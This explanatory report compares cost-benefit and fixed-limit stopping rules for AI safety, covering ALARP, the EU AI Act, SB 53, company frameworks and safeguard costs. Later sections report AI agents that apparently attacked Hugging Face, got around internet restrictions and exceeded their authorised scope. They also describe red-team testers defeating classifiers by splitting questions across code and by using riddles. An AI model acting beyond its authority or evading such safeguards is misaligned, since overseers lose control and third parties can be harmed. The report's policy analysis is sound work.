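# When to Stop Spending on AI Safety Measures: Cost-Benefit Stopping Rules and Fixed Limits

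## What a cost-benefit stopping rule is

A cost-benefit stopping rule requires the maker of something dangerous to keep adding safety measures until the next one costs too much relative to the harm it would prevent. Courts and regulators developed such rules for mines, harbours, factories and power stations. The best known is the British duty to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

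AI developers need a stopping rule because they can always do more to make a model safer. A company that has trained its model to refuse requests for help with a weapon can add a second model to screen the answers. It can then pay outside experts to attack the whole system, release the model only to vetted customers, or delay the release for a month and test again. Each step would probably remove some risk, but none would remove all of it. Any company that releases a model has therefore stopped somewhere, and it needs a reason for stopping there. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), faces the same problem with physical barriers. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, describes the temptation to require one barrier after another. It explains that some accidents will happen even where a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP),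 because only ending the activity removes the risk entirely.

A mitigation is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the existing mitigations in place. Expected harm, which measures that risk, is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its size, usually over one year. Incremental cost and benefit are what one further mitigation costs and how much harm it prevents, given those already in place.

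In an invented example, a developer believes that its model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of contributing to an incident that costs £50 million, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to one that costs £1 billion. The expected harm is £0.5 million plus £1 million, or £1.5 million a year. A new filter would halve the chance of the smaller incident and do nothing about the larger one, so its incremental benefit is £250,000 a year. Running it costs £400,000 a year. If the developer already had a filter that caught most of the same requests, the new one would prevent much less harm. For this reason, HSE tells its inspectors to measure each option against the present situation.

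### Three ways of treating cost

Whether the developer must install that filter depends on which rule applies. C is the incremental cost of a measure, and ΔH is the amount by which it reduces expected harm.

Under equal balancing, the developer must take the measure if C is less than ΔH and may refuse it otherwise. The classic statement of this rule comes from the Second Circuit's negligence decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour after men from a tug had adjusted her lines badly. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and she sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the man in charge of her had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the man's absence made the barge's owner partly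 at fault. He reasoned that the owner was liable if the burden B of adequate precautions was less than the probability P that a barge would break away times the gravity L of the resulting injury. He did not assign numbers to these variables, but he held that it was fair to require a man aboard during the working hours of daylight in a crowded wartime harbour. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. Like many AI safeguards, this precaution would have reduced the harm after something went wrong.

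Hand's formula compares the burden (B) with the whole expected loss. Where a precaution removes only part of the risk, B should be compared with the part removed, ΔH. On that reading, the developer in the example may refuse the filter, since £400,000 exceeds £250,000. Whether courts decide cases this way is disputed. Wright (2003) argues that Richard Posner, the judge and scholar who did most to promote the formula, never managed to use it to settle the question of negligence in any of his own cases. It may be better to treat the formula as a description of what a careful person weighs than as a calculation that judges perform.

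ALARP reverses the presumption. The developer must take the measure unless C is *grossly* out of proportion to ΔH, meaning that C is greater than D × ΔH, where D, the disproportion factor, is larger than one. HSE says £1 million is obviously too much to spend to spare five employees bruised knees, but obviously not too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. The filter costs 1.6 times its benefit, and a developer would struggle to argue that this is grossly disproportionate. HSE has published no formula for D, so cases between the extremes depend on judgement. HSE does not consider a firm's size or finances, and where several options pass the test, it expects the firm to choose the one with the lowest residual risk, even if another is much cheaper.

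A third standard, "as far as technically feasible", leaves out C when read literally. If engineers can build the filter, the developer must install it, whether it costs £400,000 or £400 million. Older English law had a similar standard. According to Gilles (2002), *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, before the nineteenth century a defendant could plead "inevitable accident" only if he had taken every practicable precaution, with no comparison of costs and benefits. The usual objection is that such a standard produces absurd demands. HSE's main policy statement, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), gives the example of furniture makers having to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. An AI developer who took the standard literally might also never reach a stopping point, because another month of testing is nearly always feasible.

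A judge can also ignore cost without requiring every feasible measure. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a case about a cricket ball that flew out of the ground and hit someone on the road, Lord Reid thought it wrong to consider how difficult the remedy would be. In his view, if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. This test depends on how much risk remains, so a defendant who has done everything possible can still fail it. Gilles finds that it had almost no influence on later English judges, who went on weighing costs, especially in workplace cases. But the idea that some risks are too large to accept survived in safety regulation.

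### Edwards and the weighted scales

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was killed when a mass of material fell from the side of an underground roadway he was walking along. The wall was hard fireclay with no timber or lining, and it hid a flaw that miners call a glassy slant, a slippery surface that does not bind to the rock around it. In this case the flaw was a fossilised tree. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), CASCAIDr's summary of the case, explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and walls of every roadway that people travelled along. The duty was absolute, and an owner who breached it could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach.

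The National Coal Board, which ran the mine, replied that the wall had looked firm. It argued that if it had to line this road, it would have to line every road in every mine, which would be too expensive. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because some roads needed support and others did not, and the Board had never compared the risk with the cost of dealing with it. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "in money, time or trouble", before any accident happens. The owner has a defence only if the sacrifice is so far out of proportion that the risk is "insignificant" beside it. Asquith's passage is still in everyday use. *ALARP* (Bampton, 2025), a set of slides for a professional body, presents it as the working definition.

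An AI developer could easily repeat the Board's mistake by showing that human review of every conversation would be ruinously expensive and concluding that it owes no human review at all. Under the reasoning in *Edwards*, it would also have to consider reviewing just the small share of conversations that carry most of the danger. HSE asks for the same at industrial sites, where a measure that costs too much across the whole system may still be reasonably practicable at the locations with the highest risk or the lowest cost.

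The test in *Edwards* favours safety. The owner has to prove the disproportion, so an owner who has done no analysis loses, as does one who shows only that the cost is somewhat above the benefit. Lord Justice Tucker, in the same case, added that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should carry. HSE takes this to mean that the disproportion factor should rise with the risk, although it admits that no authoritative case law decides the point. HSE also argues that a margin in favour of safety partly compensates for imprecise risk estimates. An underestimate does more damage when the risk is large, because the error results in unexpected deaths. This argument seems strong for AI, where most of the probabilities are guesses, but it does not establish how wide the margin should be.

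The legal basis for the gross disproportion test is weaker than the regulator's confidence in it might suggest. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the safety magazine SHP, points out that *Edwards* was a civil claim for personal injury. It came a quarter of a century before the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which HSE enforces largely through criminal law. The article also reports that Lord Mance criticised the test in a later appeal, *Baker*. Gilles doubts that the word "gross" changes many results in negligence cases, because English judges weigh risk and cost by impression and rarely write out the calculation. The word could matter more to a regulator or developer that does put figures on both sides, because the two rules give different answers for a measure like the filter, which costs 1.6 times its benefit.

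In most workplaces, nobody needs to do a cost-benefit calculation. Inspectors compare what a firm does with relevant good practice, meaning the measures HSE already accepts as standard for that hazard. When a technology is new and no such practice exists, HSE expects firms to follow what good practice they can, then weigh the remaining risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it further.

### The three zones

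ALARP by itself sets no limit on how much risk may remain. If every remaining measure is grossly too expensive, the owner has met the duty. HSE sees this as a fault of cost-benefit criteria in general, since some risks are too likely or too terrible for society to accept, whatever the cost. It therefore places the ALARP duty within a framework of three zones, which began in nuclear power. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, the inquiry's inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, asked HSE to publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE did so in 1988. Other regulators and industries then adopted the approach, according to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a paper that Holmes, an HSE official, wrote in a personal capacity.

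Risks in the top zone are intolerable. HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue it. People tolerate risks in the middle zone for the sake of the benefits, provided that someone has assessed them properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and reviews them periodically. Risks in the bottom zone are broadly acceptable, comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually press for further reductions.

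HSE's figures for the boundaries refer to one person's chance of being killed in a year.

| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Between intolerable and tolerable | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Between tolerable and broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE adds a separate criterion for accidents at a single major industrial site, under which an accident that kills fifty or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

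HSE calls these numbers guidelines and says that the upper ones "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, both far below the upper boundary for workers. Most industries therefore sit in the middle zone or lower, where the ALARP duty is the main constraint. HSE may still act when the average risk is below the bottom boundary. The public's risk of death from gas was that low in the late 1990s, at about 1 in 1.5 million a year, but HSE took action against landlords who skipped safety checks because their tenants ran a much greater risk than the average.

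Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues report that industry uses the 2001 boundaries widely, and the title of their paper, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, suggests they think the results are poor. One possible mistake is to treat the bottom boundary as the stopping point. The duty to take reasonably practicable measures applies in every zone, so a firm with a very low risk must still adopt a cheap measure that would lower it further. Another is to forget that the main figures are for one individual. If each of a hundred million users of the same AI model faces a one-in-a-million risk of death a year, the expected toll is a hundred deaths a year. HSE recognises that the total risk across a population may be unacceptable even when each person's share is tiny.

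### ALARA, and the difference between limits, triggers and targets

Radiation protection has its own version of the duty, "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Holmes calls ALARP the British equivalent, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably. But they have different origins, and ALARP carries the gross disproportion test from *Edwards*, while nothing in the phrase ALARA fixes how far cost may exceed benefit. ALARA also belongs to a system with fixed limits. The ICRP, the international commission whose recommendations guide radiation protection, combines the principle of optimising protection with dose limits and with constraints on the dose from particular sources. Harrison (2024) gives the limit for members of the public in planned situations as one millisievert a year. According to HSE's *Enforcement management model (EMM)*, the British regulations of 1999 used dose limits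 to prevent injuries that appear only above a threshold dose, such as reddening of the skin. For harms without such a threshold, employers had to restrict doses so far as was reasonably practicable.

A dose limit is one kind of number among several that turn up in safety rules, and the differences decide what a developer has to do:

- A legal limit is a level of risk (or of something that stands in for risk, such as a radiation dose) that nobody may exceed, whatever it costs to comply.
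- A trigger is a value, such as the amount of computing power that went into training a model, above which certain duties begin, and it leaves open how much risk is allowed.
- A target is a level that a regulator or company aims for and uses in judging performance, like the numerical targets for nuclear accidents that ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, distinguishes from "legal" dose limits and does not oblige operators to use.

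## Which stopping rule binds an AI developer

The rule that binds an AI developer depends on what it sells and where. A company that sells software for screening job applicants in the EU comes under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act. A company that trains a very large general-purpose model comes under a different part of the same Act, and California requires the biggest such companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. American courts can hold either company liable for negligence if its product injures someone. These rules differ on whether a developer may consider cost, and several let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

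### Article 9 of the AI Act

Article 9 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. The areas it covers include biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The provider, usually the company that developed the system and sells it, must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and manage them throughout the system's life.

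The stopping rule in paragraph 5 of the official text (European Commission, *Article 9*) has two tests. The provider's measures must bring the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development".

A provider can pass one test and fail the other. It may have made every feasible improvement and still have a system too dangerous to sell, just as the cricket club in *Bolton v Stone* might have had to stop playing. Or its system may already be acceptably safe while its engineers know of one more feasible improvement, which on a literal reading it must make whatever it costs. In HSE's three zones, "acceptable" works like the upper boundary, and "technically feasible" replaces the ALARP duty below it, without the comparison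 of cost and benefit.

Other parts of the article make this less strict. Paragraph 3 limits it to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through design, development or technical information. Paragraph 2 provides for "appropriate and targeted" measures, and paragraph 4 for "an appropriate balance" in carrying them out. The feasibility test applies only to design and development. Where design cannot eliminate a risk, the provider must add "adequate mitigation and control measures", but only "where appropriate".

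Suppose the hypothetical filter, which costs £400,000 a year and prevents £250,000 of expected harm, were used in a high-risk system. If the authorities regard it as part of the system's design, the provider must install it because engineers can build it. If they regard it as a control added around the system, the provider can argue that a filter costing more than it saves is not appropriate. Article 9 does not settle which description is right, set a level of acceptable risk, or specify who judges that level.

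### The case against ignoring cost

The Commission's original 2021 proposal was stricter, requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that such a rule is unworkable if it leaves no room for cost, and that it encourages firms to hide their reasoning about money.

Developers can always add another safety measure, so a developer required to go "as far as possible" cannot tell when it has gone far enough. Cost will influence where it stops, but it cannot admit this, so it has to justify the decision in some other way. If the law let developers argue openly from cost, they would have to defend their figures and reasoning, and a regulator could challenge both.

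Fraser and Bello y Villarino take their evidence from medical devices. EU law already required manufacturers to reduce device risks as far as possible, and manufacturers relied on ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for such devices. The standard treated "as far as possible" as roughly equivalent to ALARP. Manufacturers could therefore weigh cost, with a heavy bias towards safety, and they commonly left risks alone if they scored low for both probability and severity. The Commission objected in 2010, and the 2012 European edition of the standard stated that manufacturers had to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

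The companies that certify devices, known as notified bodies, had to apply the new wording. In 2014 their industry group reported that the change had left it unclear how much risk reduction a device needed before it could be sold in Europe. Some consultants told manufacturers who wanted to consider the economics of a risk to do so in a separate document, which would leave the certification file with no sign that managers had considered cost.

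Certifiers have since come to accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer has done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this defeats the purpose of a strict rule. In its draft request for AI standards, the Commission defined the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability, which need not include research that is still experimental. They find this definition close to circular, because it is unclear whether the standards follow the state of the art or determine it. If the phrase means good industry practice, smaller developers will copy the large ones. In January 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, so that OpenAI would not outcompete it. A rule that forbids firms to consider cost could then end up following the commercial decisions of the biggest firms.

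The device rules also show that a safety measure may cost money or make the product less useful. The 2017 regulation on medical devices defines "as far as possible" to mean reducing risk "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer therefore does not have to lower the power of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current, until it no longer works. The AI proposal borrowed the wording of the device rules but left out this definition. Read strictly, the proposal could have required the provider of a medical triage system to make it so cautious that doctors gained little from using it.

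Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, based on the likelihood and severity of the harm, the cost of precautions and their effect on the usefulness of the activity. This test can be stricter than "as far as possible" because it can rule out a system whose benefits are too small for the risk that remains after every precaution. They also suggested ALARP as a compromise because they thought a disproportion factor that rises with the risk suited the small chance of very serious harm from AI.

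### The case for ignoring cost

A developer knows its own costs much better than any regulator, and the harm that a measure would prevent is often a guess. If cost is a defence, the developer supplies both figures and gains by overstating the cost and understating the harm. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that commercial developers have an interest in resolving uncertainties this way. Under a rule that ignores cost, an inspector only needs to ask whether engineers could build the measure, and a competitor's product may be enough to prove that they could.

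Another question is who is entitled to make the trade-off. High-risk systems can affect whether someone gets a job or a loan, or how the police treat them. Even judges, who have constitutional authority to weigh rights against other interests, find this difficult. Engineers at a company have no such authority, and they would be weighing those rights before anyone had used the system. A strict rule would at least forbid them to trade someone's rights for a saving. Fraser and Bello y Villarino grant that it would have symbolic force against reckless firms.

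The evidence from medical devices does not fully answer these points. The advice to keep separate documents shows that some consultants recommended concealment, but it does not establish how many manufacturers practised it. The certifiers were uncertain, as their complaint shows, but this is not evidence that devices became less safe or that useful ones left the market. A defender of the strict rule could reply that a firm with a hidden cost analysis is breaking the rule, and that better enforcement is the remedy.

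Even so, the defender has to explain where risk reduction ends, because engineers could nearly always build one more measure. ALARP partly addresses the worry about abuse, since the firm has to prove gross disproportion. It does less to guard against a harm estimate that looks precise but is mostly guesswork, because a regulator may have no better estimate to compare it with.

### What the enacted text kept

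In 2023, the European Parliament proposed several amendments that would have allowed for reasonableness. The final text adopted some of Parliament's wording but left out much of the substance.

| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Enacted Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to reduce risk | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
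| Test for the remaining risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Role for outside experts and stakeholders | None | Yes, "when relevant" | None |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | None | Yes | None |

Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought one advantage of "technically feasible" was that the Commission had no record of interpreting it literally. But they thought the phrase would work only if courts and regulators read it together with the Parliament's references to reasonableness. Lawmakers then removed the most important of those references. They kept the limit to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate, which came from the Council, the body that represents the member states.

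Providers can still argue that cost should count. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal article, interprets "acceptable residual risk" through precaution, proportionality and ALARP. Less strict wording elsewhere in Article 9 supports that reading, but paragraph 5 does not require it.

A 2026 amendment to the Act gives the literal reading some support. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system is not meant to produce such material but could foreseeably and repeatedly be made to, its provider escapes the ban by having "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely.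 The same lawmakers left "technically feasible" in Article 9, so a court might infer that they meant something stricter by it. The inference is not strong, because a ban on one kind of output and a general duty to manage risk are different sorts of rule.

### The delay and the draft standard

No provider has yet had to comply with Article 9. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the compliance date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

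The main reasons the regulation gives for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. According to the regulation, compliance costs could rise so much without them that the original date was no longer justified. Lawmakers therefore considered cost when they set the rule's start date, although the rule, read literally, would stop providers from considering it.

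The standards matter because a provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply. The EU published the reference for EN 18286, the first such standard for the quality management of high-risk AI, in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The risk management standard was still a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) to their members for comment in May 2026. Germany's standards institute, DIN, scheduled a public consultation on the German edition (2026) for 11 September to 11 November.

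The draft standard sets no stopping point for providers. According to the summary in DIN's *AI Risk Management*, providers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Fraser and Bello y Villarino had worried that standards bodies, whose members come mostly from industry, would end up making political decisions about acceptable risk. The draft instead leaves those decisions to each company. An inspector could check that a company wrote down its criteria and met them, but would have no common level to judge the criteria against.

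Outsiders may also have limited time to change this. Under a temporary measure to speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, and they then hold comments from the consultation for the next version of the standard (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If they use this shortcut for risk management, an objection to the missing risk levels might have no effect on the first edition. Separately, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to make the drafting of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

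### General-purpose models

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models that customers adapt for many purposes. The AI Act sets separate duties for the most capable of these, which it calls general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. The Act does not prohibit training above this threshold. One product can involve both these duties and the rules for high-risk uses. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a tool that evaluates job candidates. The tool is high-risk because of its use, and the model underneath it may also pose systemic risks.

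The developer of such a model can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it meets its duties. The Code is voluntary and has limited legal effect, and it does not give the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk "in terms of model capabilities", including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory then uses these tiers, or other criteria it can justify, to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It should go ahead with the model only if they are.

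The Code also requires a safety margin, to allow for mistakes in the assessment and for mitigations that work less well than expected. For example, a hypothetical developer that accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a certain disaster would, with a tenfold margin, have to bring its estimate down to 1 in 100,000. The disproportion factor in ALARP also allows for error, but it raises the amount the developer must be willing to spend, whereas the Code's margin keeps the estimated risk further below a limit that the developer sets. The acceptance test does not take into account the cost of the next measure, so a developer that is safely below its limit can pass without taking a further precaution, even a very cheap one.

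*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary risk management as setting criteria first, then measuring the risk and reducing it until the criteria are met. The paper finds that the safety practices emerging for the most advanced models often fit poorly with established methods, and that most AI risk standards date from before such models existed. Setting the criteria first prevents a developer from deciding what is acceptable after seeing its results, but only if the developer cannot easily change the criteria later.

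### Negligence and California's SB 53

Under American negligence law, a developer has to take reasonable care, and a court can openly weigh the factors in the Hand formula, including cost. The duty does not depend on the size of a model or on a list of uses. But a court usually applies it after someone has been harmed, so the developer has to predict what a judge or jury will later think reasonable.

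Following the rest of the industry is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case that Learned Hand decided fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. He found a tugboat's owner at fault for not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugs did not carry one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer may be legally required to use a cheap and effective safeguard even if no competitor does. Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary documents, such as the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, can influence what courts regard as reasonable. A developer that ignores such a document could therefore have trouble in court even though no statute requires it to comply.

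California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, requires large developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The provisions that METR quotes require developers to describe how they approach these matters but do not set an acceptable level of risk.

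Under a law of this kind, cost counts if the developer's framework allows it, and the stopping point is the one the developer has written down. The law makes a published promise harder to ignore. It also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to make the promise vague, because a specific commitment is much easier to break than a general one.

### What companies promise

METR found twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for releasing a model, nine set conditions for stopping a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development. The policies usually name a dangerous capability and the protections a model with that capability must have.

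The version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined tied "acceptable" risk to safeguards of this kind. A model that reached a specified threshold needed a specified standard of protection, which Anthropic intended to "mitigate risk to acceptable levels". One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy therefore defined the stopping point by the safeguards in place, without an estimate of the deaths or losses that might still occur.

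OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability, which significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model with "Critical" capability could open an unprecedented new route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards for it even during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. None of these formulas mentions money, but "sufficiently" and "acceptable" are loose enough for a company to consider cost without saying so, which is the behaviour Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared a strict law would produce.

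The companies also differ in what they compare their models with. OpenAI asks how much more a model helps with biological and chemical weapons than the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as other companies release new models. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so its answer could change when a competitor releases a model that would enable it too.

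The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework makes such a comparison with competitors explicit in a marginal-risk clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

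These clauses rest on a sound idea, that a measure's incremental benefit depends on what would happen without it. If an attacker can get the same help from another company's model, a filter on this one prevents little harm. But if two companies both reason this way, each can justify having no filter because the other has none. Suppose a filter costs each company £400,000 a year, and filters on both models would prevent £2 million of expected harm. A filter on one model alone would prevent nothing, because attackers would switch to the other. Each company could correctly calculate that adding a filter alone has no benefit, and the £2 million of expected harm would remain although £800,000 would have prevented it. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its competitor limits how far standards can fall, but it does not lead both companies to install filters.

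Competition affected Anthropic's policy more directly. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause by one company may prevent little harm if its rivals carry on, but several companies could each use this reason to keep going. A law that makes developers follow their own frameworks does not solve this problem if they can rewrite those frameworks.

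## Estimating what a measure costs and what harm it prevents

When a rule lets a developer use cost to justify its safety decisions, the developer needs to know what each mitigation costs and how much expected harm it prevents. Most of the cost appears in the company's own accounts. The prevented harm is harder to estimate because it depends on what attackers would have done without the mitigation, which nobody can observe.

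### Computing and refused requests

Some of the most detailed public figures are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are AI models that screen conversations with another model and block the dangerous ones. They are meant to stop "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) from users seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A company that spent £10 million a year on this computing would have paid another £2.37 million. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

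That version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Testers got past it by scattering a dangerous question across computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles and code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three replacements. In the first, a single classifier judges the answer together with the prompt. In the second, a classifier that uses little computing power screens every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a classifier that uses more. The third replaces the screening classifier with a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing its answer. In the paper's example for a mid-sized model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each word or part of a word, and a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

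| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million test queries | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Answer judged together with prompt | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the old classifiers' cost, not of the cost of running the model. If the old classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 paper reported, the new system would add a little under 1%. This figure is rough because the versions protected different models.

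Besides computing, a developer pays for testers and engineers. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the last version, which would cost about £174,000 at a hypothetical rate of £100 an hour. The developer pays for testing and engineering once for each version, however many customers it has, but pays for computing with every request.

The systems in the table differ more than fortyfold in how much computing they use. If a developer had rejected the idea of judging answers together with prompts because it used 50% more computing than the old system, that conclusion would soon have been out of date. A cost estimate for an AI safeguard should therefore include a date, and a developer that rejects a measure because of one should check the estimate again when the technique improves.

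Cunningham and colleagues measured the final refusal rate of 0.05% in a "shadow deployment" on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. Such a deployment normally scores live requests without blocking them, so the test could not show whether annoyed customers would have left. The 0.05% also includes requests that deserved to be refused, so the rate of wrong refusals must be lower, but it cannot be calculated from the published figure.

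An average over all customers can also hide a heavy burden on a few. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe alone, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A toxicologist may be refused every week, even if someone who uses the model to write novels never is.

Even a tiny refusal rate can cost more than the computing. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and refuses 0.05% of them, or 50,000 requests. If 40,000 of those are harmless and each refusal wastes £1 worth of somebody's time, refusing harmless requests costs £14.6 million a year. This cost would not appear in the developer's accounts unless customers left.

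### Delay and cancelled releases

Safety measures delayed OpenAI's work several times in 2026. In August, after finding that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September, another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*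 (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

The cost of delaying a release for safety work depends on whether the model's successor is delayed too, so it can't be found by adding up all the sales planned for that period. For example, a developer might expect a new model to earn £30 million a month more than the old one, after running costs, until a successor replaces it a year later. If safety work delays both the release and the successor by two months, the company earns the same money slightly later and loses little more than the interest. If the successor still arrives on its original date, the new model has only ten months to earn, and the delay costs £60 million. Rented chips add to the cost if they sit idle during the delay.

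The cost of shelving a model is the profit the company would have made from releasing it, minus whatever it can still earn from a corrected version. Money already spent on training doesn't count, because it is gone whether or not the company releases the model. If the model exceeds its authority, the estimate of lost profit should be cautious, because some customers would have suffered accidents and demanded compensation.

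### Whose costs count

A measure's estimated cost depends on whose losses are counted. If a customer gets tired of refusals and moves to a competitor, the first company loses a sale and the second gains one. Society loses only through the customer's trouble in switching, any drop in product quality, and any extra harm if the competitor has weaker safeguards. By contrast, refusing the toxicologist's requests costs the company almost nothing while she remains a customer, but it takes up her time and may slow her research.

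A developer could overstate the cost of a safety measure by counting all its lost sales, including those that went to competitors, and comparing the total with the harm to strangers. A critic could understate the cost by counting harm to everyone but only the company's computing bill, which leaves out people who would have benefited from a delayed model. The test in *Edwards* offers limited help because most of the sacrifice in a mine fell on the owner, whereas much of it in AI falls on customers. It therefore seems best to list the costs to the firm, its customers and everyone else separately, so that a regulator can see which costs the argument depends on and remove sales that merely moved to a competitor.

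### The harm a model adds to cybercrime

On the benefit side, the first step is to estimate how much harm the AI model adds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, work this out for cybercrime, as part of an attempt to compare different companies' capability thresholds. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

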